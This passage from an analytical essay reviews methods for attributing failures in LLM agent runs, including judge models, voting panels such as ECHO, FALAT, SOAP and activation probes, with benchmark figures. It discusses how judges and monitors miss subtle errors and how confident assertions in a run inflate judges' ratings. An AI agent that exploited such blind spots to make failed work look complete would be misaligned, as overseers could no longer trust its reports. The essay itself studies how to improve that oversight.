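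Those figures could be low even if the model's internal states mark root causes as errors. The states for a bad search and a forgotten deduction may both do so without resembling each other, which would lower the index. The comparison steps also include inherited errors, since *ReCast* counts every step except the root cause as "other". Training on labelled failures raised the index to 0.59 and 0.29, so the internal states did contain useful information. The trained system still ranked the labelled step first in only 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs and 45.4% of the others.

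### When checking is as hard as the task

Some of an agent's claims are much easier to check than to produce. A judge can check a report that a flight costs $310 with one lookup, but may have to repeat the whole search to check that it is the cheapest flight. Catching a mistake in the second claim takes about as much skill and effort as the agent would have needed to avoid it.

Scientific papers are an extreme case. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to insert errors into papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The models identified a paper's main claims and altered the text so that one claim no longer held. The altered passage had to fit the surrounding text, and a reader had to be able to detect the error from the paper alone.

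Xi and colleagues then removed the easy errors. For each error, a fresh copy of the model that had inserted it first judged whether the error was too obvious. They then told another copy that the altered paper contained an error and asked it to find the error. If it did, they discarded the error. These filters, along with the removal of a few edits that couldn't be placed in the text, reduced GPT 5's errors from 9,154 to 632 and Gemini's from 4,025 to 1,560, so a model can evidently create errors that it can't find afterwards.

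The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one inserted error each. Gemini wrote 448 of the errors and GPT 5 wrote 265. Some of the original papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. Five models read each paper and returned up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the inserted error was ranked first and how often it appeared anywhere in the list.

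| Model | Ranked first | Among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

Human reviewers accepted 110 of the 118 errors as valid scientific errors, and the automatic scoring closely matched their judgement of whether a model had found one. But the scores are low partly because the filter kept only errors that a model had already missed. A model may also lose credit for ranking a mistake already in the paper above the inserted one. All five models are about a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can find.

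*FLAWS* also shows why one reader isn't enough to measure a miss rate. GPT 5 later found 30.9% of the errors it had inserted and then missed during filtering. The second time, it read the finished PDF instead of the source text and was scored more leniently, so chance doesn't explain all of the change. Several readings under the same conditions would give a more stable estimate.

### Several small errors

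A judge may find every mistake in a run and still have no good reason to blame the failure on one of them. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of 143 runs from TRAIL contain more than one annotated error, with an average of about four per run. Not all of these errors necessarily contributed to a failure.

Suppose an agent must plan a trip for at most $1,000. It underestimates five costs by $10 each, so its plan appears to cost $980 but really costs $1,030. Correcting one or two estimates raises the apparent cost to $990 or $1,000, which is still within the limit. The agent would see that the plan is too expensive only after correcting three estimates, and any three would do. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, each mistake has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because two other corrections are needed before the outcome depends on it. Since all five mistakes are equally responsible, a judge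 who names the earliest is following a convention, as with the two errors in the refund run.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and claims that every silent failure builds up in this way. It represents the observable error as a sum of deviations,

observable error = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ,

where each δ is too small to set off any safeguard. The refund run with *r* = 0 is a counterexample. There, one outdated rate accounts for the entire $4 shortfall, and no safeguard reacts to it. Accumulation is one way for a failure to stay hidden, but a single large mistake can stay hidden too if nobody checks for it.

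### Evidence that no longer exists

Suppose an agent reads the price on a web page as $40, and a judge who opens the page a week later finds $55. The agent may have misread the price, or the shop may have changed it. The judge can't tell which happened, however carefully they read, unless the record includes the page as the agent saw it.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* proposes marking steps that can't be checked as "unknown", and warns that this label means the record has a gap, not that the step was free of failure. If a judge who must name one step as the error treats every uncheckable step as sound, the blame will shift towards steps with better records. The scheme was workable in at least one small test, where two annotators working separately agreed on the location of the first error in 41 of 48 cases. However, they had complete records already divided into steps, so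 the test doesn't show how well people agree when evidence is missing.

Developers can prevent much of this problem by saving the full result of each tool call, including web pages and document versions. But a saved copy of the outdated policy from step 3 still wouldn't show that a newer one existed.

### When the written reasoning didn't produce the action

An agent's written reasoning, which has so far served as a guide to why it acted, may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A judge could therefore find a false step that had no influence on the failure.

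Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and altered one step, for example by changing "2" to "7" or ruling out the correct option. They then deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They counted the error as having carried through if the answer became wrong, since a model that still reached the right answer hadn't had its answer determined by the altered step.

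With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the results differed greatly between sets of questions.

| Questions | Accuracy before any alteration | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the grade-school problems, Gemma ignored the alteration without comment in 94.5% of cases. The written steps mattered more as the questions became harder for the model. Jia and Mu had at first used numerical changes only on the grade-school problems, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of change. Numerical changes led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, while textual changes did so in only 6.5% on grade-school problems.

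In one study's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of change accounts for 0.8%. These figures probably understate how much the type can matter on a given task. On three computational tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including multistep arithmetic, changes to the text led to wrong answers in 18.6% to 24.2% of cases, compared with 64.5% for numerical changes.

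The experiment doesn't prove that the model made no use of the original steps in the cases where it recovered. It could still see the question, so it could have relied on a step when the step was correct and recalculated without saying so when the step was wrong. The figures for the hardest set are also less certain, because human annotators reclassified 40% of one sample of apparent carried-over errors as cases where the model had ignored the change. Large agents with tools may behave differently from the small models in the study, and a model trained specifically for reasoning carried over fewer errors.

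Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a cause from text alone. If the refund agent writes that 10% of 80 is 9 and then pays $8, the false calculation is the most obvious mistake in its reasoning, but it can't explain the payment. It is harder to notice when a subtle error isn't the cause. If the agent writes a wrong rate and then makes the wrong payment that follows from it, the rate looks like the cause whether or not the model used it. Changing the rate in the agent's written reasoning and letting it continue would help show which is true.

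### Overt errors that draw the blame

An overt error that caused the failure may be trivial to find. Yeh and colleagues left out runs that failed solely because an outside service timed out, because they considered the responsible step "trivially identifiable". But a harmless overt error can distract a judge from a harmful subtle one, as step 2 of the refund run might.

One of the simple rules that Naagarajan and Streif tested attributes a failure to the first step whose tool call returns an error. On the refund run, it would choose step 2 for every value of *r*. Tool errors are somewhat predictive of whether a run failed, with an AUROC of 0.684 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.81) on one of their collections. An error message can therefore be a reasonable sign that a run failed but a poor guide to which step caused the failure. The content filter that misled AgentRx's judge was a similar case.

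*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) tries to prevent this by having a model keep two lists. The first is for visible irregularities, which the model is not allowed to use to explain the failure. The second is for errors that may have caused the failure, and the model rates how likely it is that fixing each one alone would prevent or greatly reduce the harm. Step 2 belongs on the first list. The separation is sensible, but a model could still put a harmless failed search on the second list.

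Reassuring text can mislead a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judge models rated runs with many confident assertions 0.27 to 0.36 higher for being "completed", regardless of what the tool results showed. A judge who accepts the agent's claim of success may never look for an error.

### Separating subtlety from length and expertise

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, varies an error's subtlety while keeping the run's length and the required expertise fixed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that research on agents' failures has relied mainly on explicit signals such as crashes and error messages. Benchmarks such as the one by Yeh and colleagues exclude some of the most overt failures. Neither kind of study can directly compare subtle and overt errors in otherwise similar runs.

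Comparisons between benchmarks are weak evidence that subtle errors are harder to attribute. *ReCast* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found the labelled step in 63.6% of the planted failures in *Who&When Pro* but only 19.0% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When, which occurred naturally. The natural errors may be subtler, but the runs also differ in length, which is largely why picking a step at random succeeds 25.7% of the time on the planted failures and 5.8% on the natural ones. The benchmarks also differ in the expertise a judge needs.

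*FLAWS* comes closer, because all its errors are in papers from the same conference. The errors GPT 5 inserted were harder to find than Gemini's for every model tested. DeepSeek, which inserted none, included 28.3% of GPT 5's errors and 39.3% of Gemini's among its ten passages. Errors of the same general kind can evidently differ in difficulty even when the papers are similar in length and field. But the two sets contain different selections of papers, GPT 5's filter was stricter, and the only measure of subtlety is whether models found the errors.

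A better experiment would change a single line of a run. In the subtle version of the refund run, the agent opens the outdated policy, which is not marked as outdated. In the overt version, the policy is headed "Superseded", and the agent ignores the heading. A researcher would add this heading to a finished record, so that both versions have the same length, later steps and wrong payment. Each judge would see only one version and name the step that introduced the wrong rate. Asking judges who was careless would be a mistake, because an agent that ignores the heading has less excuse.

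The researcher would need about 170 independent runs of each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 45%. She could then vary the other features separately. Giving half the judges the current policy would make checking easier without altering the run. If that removed the gap between the versions, the judges' difficulty would have come from missing information, not from trouble following the agent's reasoning. Moving some unrelated lookups from before the error to after it would lengthen the delay without changing the total number of steps.

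The test could also keep the error message from the harmless search at step 2 in half the runs and replace it with a successful search in the other half. If judges found the outdated policy more often without the message, the overt error would have been drawing blame away from the subtle one. If the message made no difference, there would be less reason to worry about distraction, at least for similar judges and runs.

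## When the judge is a panel of models

When a judge model misses a subtle error or blames a harmless failed search, a developer can change how the model reads the run or have several judges vote. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on Who&When, which contains short runs by automatically assembled teams and longer runs by Magentic-One.

### Three ways to read a run

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods when they introduced the dataset in 2025. A judge can read the whole run at once and name an agent and a step. It can read step by step, check for a mistake after each step, and stop at the first one it finds. Or it can use binary search, deciding which half of the run contains the mistake and repeating this with that half until one step remains.

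A judge that reads step by step stops at the first step it flags, so a false alarm keeps it from reaching a later mistake. In the refund run, it would stop at step 2 if it counted the malformed search as a mistake. In the Magentic-One runs, an average of about 15 steps come before the labelled mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 46% chance of getting through 15 of them (0.95¹⁵). Binary search needs about six decisions for a run of 52 steps, but one wrong decision discards the right step. A judge that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time would reach the right step in 26% of runs (0.8⁶).

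In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025), Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac compared these methods with their own system, ECHO, in which several judges vote. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for judges that knew the correct answer to the agents' task and the second is for judges that didn't.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Exact step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, Magentic-One |
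|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 56.3 / 53.0 | 15.2 / 14.5 | 57.7 / 52.9 | 6.0 / 2.1 |
| Step by step | 39.7 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 36.0 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 6.9 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| ECHO | 68.8 / 67.2 | 28.8 / 27.2 | 68.4 / 67.9 | 28.1 / 26.8 |

Among the three older methods, reading the whole run at once works best for naming the agent and is usually worst for naming the step. ECHO's biggest advantage is in naming the exact step in the Magentic-One runs, where it found about 16 of 58 labelled steps and none of the older methods found more than about four. In the short runs, with the answer supplied, it found only about two more steps than the step-by-step method. When Banerjee and colleagues accepted any step within five of the label, ECHO's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose to 61.4%, but that tolerance covers up to 11 steps,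 about a third of the median run of 32.

### How ECHO works

ECHO reaches a verdict in three stages.

1. For each step, a program condenses the rest of the run, keeping less detail about steps that are further away. It keeps the neighbouring steps in full, extracts a key decision from steps two or three away (up to 50 words), summarises steps four to six away (up to 20 words), and reduces the rest to milestones (up to 15 words).
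2. Three analysts separately name the responsible agent or agents and the wrong step, and rate their own confidence from 0 to 1. They are all the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness.
3. A program discards conclusions with a confidence below 0.3, adds up the confidence behind each remaining answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

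ECHO draws the three analysts at random from six roles. The conservative analyst requires strong, clear evidence, and the liberal one accepts moderate confidence. The detail-focused analyst examines exact wording, while the pattern-focused one follows errors through the run. The skeptical analyst questions every assumption, including whether the supplied answer is right. The general analyst looks for the "most obvious and impactful mistakes".

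Only the liberal and detail-focused analysts have instructions to look for subtle errors. Four of the 20 possible panels of three include neither of them, so in about one run in five, no analyst on the panel has those instructions.

The condensing program extracts text by searching for fixed phrases, which vary by purpose. When tracing how errors spread, it searches for words such as "error", "mistake", "failed" and "unable". It would probably match the malformed search at step 2 of the refund run, but an agent that confidently adopts the wrong rate at step 3 is unlikely to use any of those words. If nothing matches, the program keeps the beginning of the step's first sentence, which may not contain the mistake.

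This weakness may not have affected the results, because the code Banerjee and colleagues published uses more general phrases instead, such as "Therefore" and "I conclude". It also gives each analyst the full text of every step and adds only one shortened example of the layered context. If the experiments worked the same way, the layers would have made little difference to the analysts' verdicts. But the published code is incomplete and cannot run as printed, so the experiments must have used a somewhat different version.

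### What "objective" means in ECHO

Banerjee and colleagues write that ECHO maintains "objective evaluation criteria". Their prompts show that by "objective" they mean impartial. An analyst conducts "an impartial investigation" of all the agents, "without forced bias" according to a comment in the code.

In their earlier variants, by contrast, a separate model examined each step and had to blame it. Its instructions included "You must argue that YOUR agent caused the error." Another model then read all the arguments and chose the most convincing. In the refund run, one model would have had to argue that the correct order lookup at step 4 caused the error. The final judge might have found that argument persuasive, so removing the instruction is a sensible change.

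But the new prompts contain no criterion for a wrong step. Each analyst has to name the agent that "most likely caused the final wrong answer" and the step where the mistake occurred. The analyst must decide alone whether relying on an outdated policy in good faith is a mistake, whether a repeated error counts again, and what it means to cause a wrong answer. AgentRx's judge at least gets a log of violated constraints, whereas ECHO's analysts get only the run and sometimes the correct answer.

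The roles also build disagreement into the panel. A conservative analyst and a liberal one can interpret the same evidence the same way and still return different verdicts, because their instructions set different thresholds. This may be a useful way to generate several hypotheses, but a rule-bound criterion should do the opposite and give the same verdict whenever the evidence is interpreted the same way.

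### Which part of ECHO helped?

Banerjee and colleagues built ECHO in stages and measured each version. These are the results with the correct answer supplied.

| Version | Agent, assembled teams | Exact step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring steps only | 46.1% | 15.7% | 28.6%* | 15.1%* |
| Layered context | 52.3% | 19.2% | 44.7%* | 17.0%* |
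| "Objective analysis" | 65.1% | 46.1% | 61.0% | 23.2% |
| Separate analyses of agent and step (final ECHO) | 68.8% | 28.8% | 68.4% | 28.1% |

\* Shorter runs only.

Moving to "objective analysis" improved every score, but it also dropped the instruction to blame a particular step, replaced the separate models for each step with three analysts who each considered the whole run, and replaced the final judge with a weighted vote. Any of these changes could account for the improvement. Banerjee and colleagues also used different samples of Magentic-One runs before and after the change, because the earlier versions used so many tokens that they tested them only on shorter runs.

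A fairer test of impartiality would keep the panel and the vote and change only the instructions. Testing the panel would mean comparing a single impartial analyst with three. Banerjee and colleagues report neither comparison. They also tried six analysts, who found the exact step in 25.9% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 28.1% for three. The difference is well within chance, but the larger panel didn't bring a large improvement.

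The final change, which split the question into one analysis of the agent and another of the step, reduced exact-step accuracy on short runs from 46.1% to 28.8%, or from about 58 of the 126 runs to 36. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a model handles a short run best in a single analysis, while a long run leaves it less capacity to answer both questions at once. If so, developers should choose the version according to the length of the run. The usual headline figure for ECHO, 27–28% for the exact step, is also well below the 46.1% that a similar panel achieved on the short runs.

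ECHO's accuracy also depends on the model. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, its accuracy on the exact step fell to 16.4%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent accuracy rose from 68.4% to 78.8%, but step accuracy stayed about the same, at 26.9%. Banerjee and colleagues don't specify which model they used for the three older methods, so some of ECHO's advantage over those methods may come from the model.

The paper's abstract claims "particular strength in cases involving subtle reasoning errors", but none of the paper's tables separates subtle errors from overt ones. They divide the results by team type, availability of the answer, tolerance, model, context-condensing method and panel size. The claim may be true, but these results don't test it. Every label in Who&When comes with a written explanation, so two annotators could sort the 184 labelled errors by whether they left a sign in the record, and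 anyone could then score ECHO separately on each group.

### When voting helps

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that three judges answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that they err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

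P(majority right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.6, the majority of three judges is right 64.8% of the time, and if *p* is 0.8, it is right 89.6% of the time. Adding judges moves both figures towards 100%. But if *p* is 0.4, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding judges moves that figure towards zero.

A judge that finds the exact step 28% of the time is well below one half. Voting can still help, because the judge chooses among many steps and wrong judges may scatter their votes. Let *c* be the probability that two wrong judges name the same step. If only one of three judges is right and the other two name different steps, there is a three-way tie, and a random choice is right a third of the time. The panel is then right with probability

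*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *c*).

With *p* = 0.28, the panel is right 33.6% of the time if wrong judges never coincide, but only 26.4% if they coincide half the time. Setting the formula equal to *p* shows that, when *p* is below one half, the panel beats a single judge only if

*c* < *p* / (1 − *p*),

which is 0.39 in this case.

Subtle errors probably raise *c*. Many judges who don't notice that the policy at step 3 of the refund run is outdated will pick step 2, which has an error message, or step 7, where the wrong payment appears, rather than choosing at random. Their shared mistake would then win the vote. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls a related problem "downstream contamination", in which later steps show stronger signs of failure than the mistake that led to them. In one of its examples, an agent's code fails to handle an empty search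 result, and the crash report appears only at the next step.

ECHO's results suggest that its analysts share many mistakes. Suppose that each analyst found the right step 24% of the time, independently of the others, and that wrong analysts never agreed. Three analysts would then score about 28%, as they did in ECHO, but six would score about 50%. ECHO's six scored 25.9%, with a sampling error of about 11 points either way over 58 runs. The assumption that wrong analysts never agree is extreme, but one would expect six copies of one model to share mistakes when they read the same text.

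Using models from different companies should help only if the models fail on different runs. Some evidence suggests that they often fail on the same ones. All five models that Xi and colleagues tested did worse on errors inserted by GPT 5 than on errors inserted by Gemini, and Han and Kim's clearer rubric made judges from three companies agree more with one another but no more with experts.

Voting can fail to improve accuracy simply because the judges all find the same runs hard. For example, each judge might answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time on easy runs and 10% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are about easy runs and half about hard ones, each judge averages 50%. A majority vote of three such judges, whose errors are independent within each group, raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easy runs but lowers it to 2.8% on the hard ones, so the average is still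 50%.

A study could measure most of this by publishing which runs each judge got wrong, alongside the average scores. If two judges are each right on half the runs and err independently, they should both be wrong on about a quarter of them. A much larger overlap would be a reason not to pay for the additional judge.

### Confidence as a weight

ECHO weights each vote by the analyst's stated confidence. This helps if the stated confidences are calibrated, meaning that analysts who report 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues don't report whether more confident analysts were right more often.

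Weighting votes by confidence can also override a majority. Suppose one analyst blames step 2 of the refund run with a confidence of 0.9, because the error message is unmistakable, while two others blame step 3 with a confidence of 0.4 each, because they suspect the policy but can't check it. Step 2 wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Analysts should have low confidence about an error that leaves no sign, so the weighting systematically favours overt errors.

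The analysts' roles also distort the numbers. The prompts set a high confidence threshold for a conservative analyst and encourage a liberal one to act on moderate confidence, so a difference between their scores may reflect their instructions more than the evidence.

ECHO adds its analysts' confidence scores, so two analysts at 0.6 outvote one at 0.9. Even if the scores were calibrated, they would need a different formula. For independent judges answering a yes-or-no question, the best weight is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge should outvote five of the weaker ones.

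ECHO's published code also takes a vote on whether one agent or several were at fault before it counts the votes for a step. In the refund run, for example, one agent might handle steps 1 to 5 and another steps 6 and 7.

| Analyst | Who was at fault | Step named | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent | 3 | 0.60 |
| B | Both agents | 3 | 0.50 |
| C | Both agents | 6 | 0.55 |

"Both agents" wins by 1.05 to 0.60, so the program ignores analyst A. It then chooses step 6 over step 3 by 0.55 to 0.50, although two of the three analysts named step 3 and their combined confidence was twice that of the analyst who named step 6.

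Developers could at least use disagreement within a panel to choose which runs to read themselves. ECHO's code requests a review if the analysts' confidence scores differ by more than 0.5 or if they reach more than two types of conclusion. But the prompt allows only two types, one agent or several, and the code doesn't compare the steps the analysts name. Three analysts who chose three different steps, each with a confidence of 0.7, wouldn't trigger a review. Comparing the steps would be a simple improvement.

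### Judges that can't solve the task

A judge that couldn't have computed the refund correctly will have trouble detecting the agent's mistake. Giving the judge the correct answer can partly make up for this. Suppose *r* is 1 and the judge is given the correct payment, $11. It finds the missing deduction at step 6, applies it, and gets 8 − 1 = $7. Since $7 still isn't $11, the judge has evidence of another mistake and a reason to question the 10% rate, even without the current policy.

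*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports how much having the answer helped judges on CORRECT-ERROR, a collection of 2,226 failed runs on questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows how often they found the exact step where a run went wrong.

| Judge | Method | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Step by step | 31.2% | 52.0% |
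| Qwen3.5-9B | Whole run at once | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 44.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | Whole run at once | 28.4% | 24.5% |

Giving the judge the answer helped a great deal when it read step by step, but not at all when it read everything at once. A judge reading step by step has to assess each step before seeing where it leads, so knowing the answer may help it more. Whatever the reason, supplying the answer helps only if the judge uses it to check the steps.

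ECHO's scores change by only one or two points when its analysts are given the correct answer. Banerjee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the correct answer is usually unknown when an agent fails in real use. The small change could also mean that the analysts make little use of the answer. Their prompts include no instruction to work back from it or to redo any calculation.

These comparisons are only indirect evidence about judges that can't solve a task. A direct test would have each judge attempt the task before seeing the run, then compare its judging accuracy on the tasks it solved with its judging accuracy on those it failed. If the gap were large, adding judges that fail the same tasks would help little.

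### Newer methods and newer models

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, give a single judge a more explicit procedure. Before seeing the steps, the model reads the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, and lists the kinds of error to look for. It then summarises the run at three levels of detail, marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them. For example, a later step can build on an earlier one, correct it, or introduce a new deviation. The model keeps up to three candidates and asks three questions about them:

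- Did this step introduce the error, or did it inherit it?
- Would correcting it produce the right final answer, if later steps could adapt?
- Which of the steps that pass both tests came earliest?

Finally, the model compares its choice with the steps up to two positions away and may change its mind.

This comes closer to a written criterion than anything in ECHO's prompts. On the refund run, it should exclude step 2, which the agent corrected, and step 7, which inherits the wrong amount. The list of likely errors may also help with subtle mistakes. One example in the prompt is "wrong time period", which could lead a judge to suspect the policy at step 3 even though nothing in the record looks wrong. But the judge would still need the current policy to confirm the suspicion. Under these prompts, the model must also judge whether a correction would make the final answer right without being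 told the right answer, and nobody replays the run to check.

FALAT's best exact-step scores were 46.0% on the assembled teams, with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on the Magentic-One runs, with DeepSeek V3.2. For a fairer comparison, Rafi and colleagues ran an earlier method, CHIEF, on the same models, and it scored 37.3% and 10.3% respectively. They didn't test ECHO, which had scored 26.8% on the Magentic-One runs with an older model, also without being given the answer. That is only one or two runs behind FALAT.

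*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* presents SOAP, a method that feeds each run to a small open model and uses the model's internal activations instead of asking any model for a verdict.

1. It averages the activations over each step, which gives one list of numbers per step.
2. It collects these lists from failed runs whose faulty steps are unknown, and finds the main directions in which they vary.
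3. It gives a step a high error score if the step's numbers lie only weakly along a chosen group of those directions, since most steps in the collection are ordinary.
4. It uses the model's attention, which indicates how much it draws on earlier text while reading a later step, to pass some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on.

If *S*ᵢ is the score of step *i* and *B*ᵢ is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it, the final score is

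*S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. The step with the highest final score is the verdict.

Using activations from Qwen3.5-9B and without access to the correct answer, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the runs by assembled teams and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. With the answer, it scored 43.4% and 34.5%, respectively. Passing scores back to earlier steps accounted for 8.5 percentage points on the assembled teams but only about one on Magentic-One. SOAP builds its collection without step labels, but it uses labels on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ.

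In one of the paper's control tests, a rule that always blames the longest step was right on 19.5% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-5 did worse without the answer, scoring 4.6% when it read the whole run at once and 18.4% when it read step by step. SOAP does better than the rule, but it gives developers only a number for each step, with no reason that anyone could check. It is more useful for deciding which steps to read first. On the assembled teams, the labelled step was among SOAP's top three 74.6% of the time.

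Newer models have made simple prompting much more competitive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* tested five recent commercial models without any panel or special procedure.

| Model | Exact step, assembled teams | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
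| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The study doesn't specify whether these models had the correct answers. Its percentages correspond to totals of 63 and 28 runs, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one run on Magentic-One. The 95% interval around the best Magentic-One score is roughly 24% to 58%.

The same study argues that small open models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. The evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise the labelled step from a model's activations. On runs by assembled teams, a probe on Qwen 7B found the step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. A second technique, grafting, strengthens the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer. It raised Qwen 7B's own accuracy to 30.2%.

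If that interpretation is right, a vote among written answers leaves out information already present in the judge models. But the probes were trained on labelled runs, so their scores may partly reflect where labels tend to fall or what kind of step annotators tend to choose. The study doesn't compare them with a classifier that uses only each step's position and length. It also doesn't explain how the reported probe was chosen from those tested at many places in each model. Picking the best place after seeing the test results would inflate the scores.

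The next table brings together the best exact-step scores for each approach.

| Approach | Correct answer supplied? | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO, final version (2025) | Yes | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| ECHO, final version (2025) | No | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| FALAT, best model for each column (2026) | No | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | No | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Yes | 43.4% | 34.5% |
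| Direct prompting, best model for each column (2026) | Not specified | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The ranking of the 2026 approaches is uncertain because the researchers used different models and test samples. Rafi and colleagues used all 184 runs, while SOAP's scores are averages over three random halves of the dataset. But prompting a 2026 model directly probably works at least as well as the 2025 panel, which suggests that a developer should try a better single judge before paying for several weaker ones.

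All these scores measure agreement with the labels in Who&When, and Ma and colleagues doubted roughly half of the Magentic-One labels they re-examined. A panel of judges that share the annotators' habits would match such labels more often without being more accurate.
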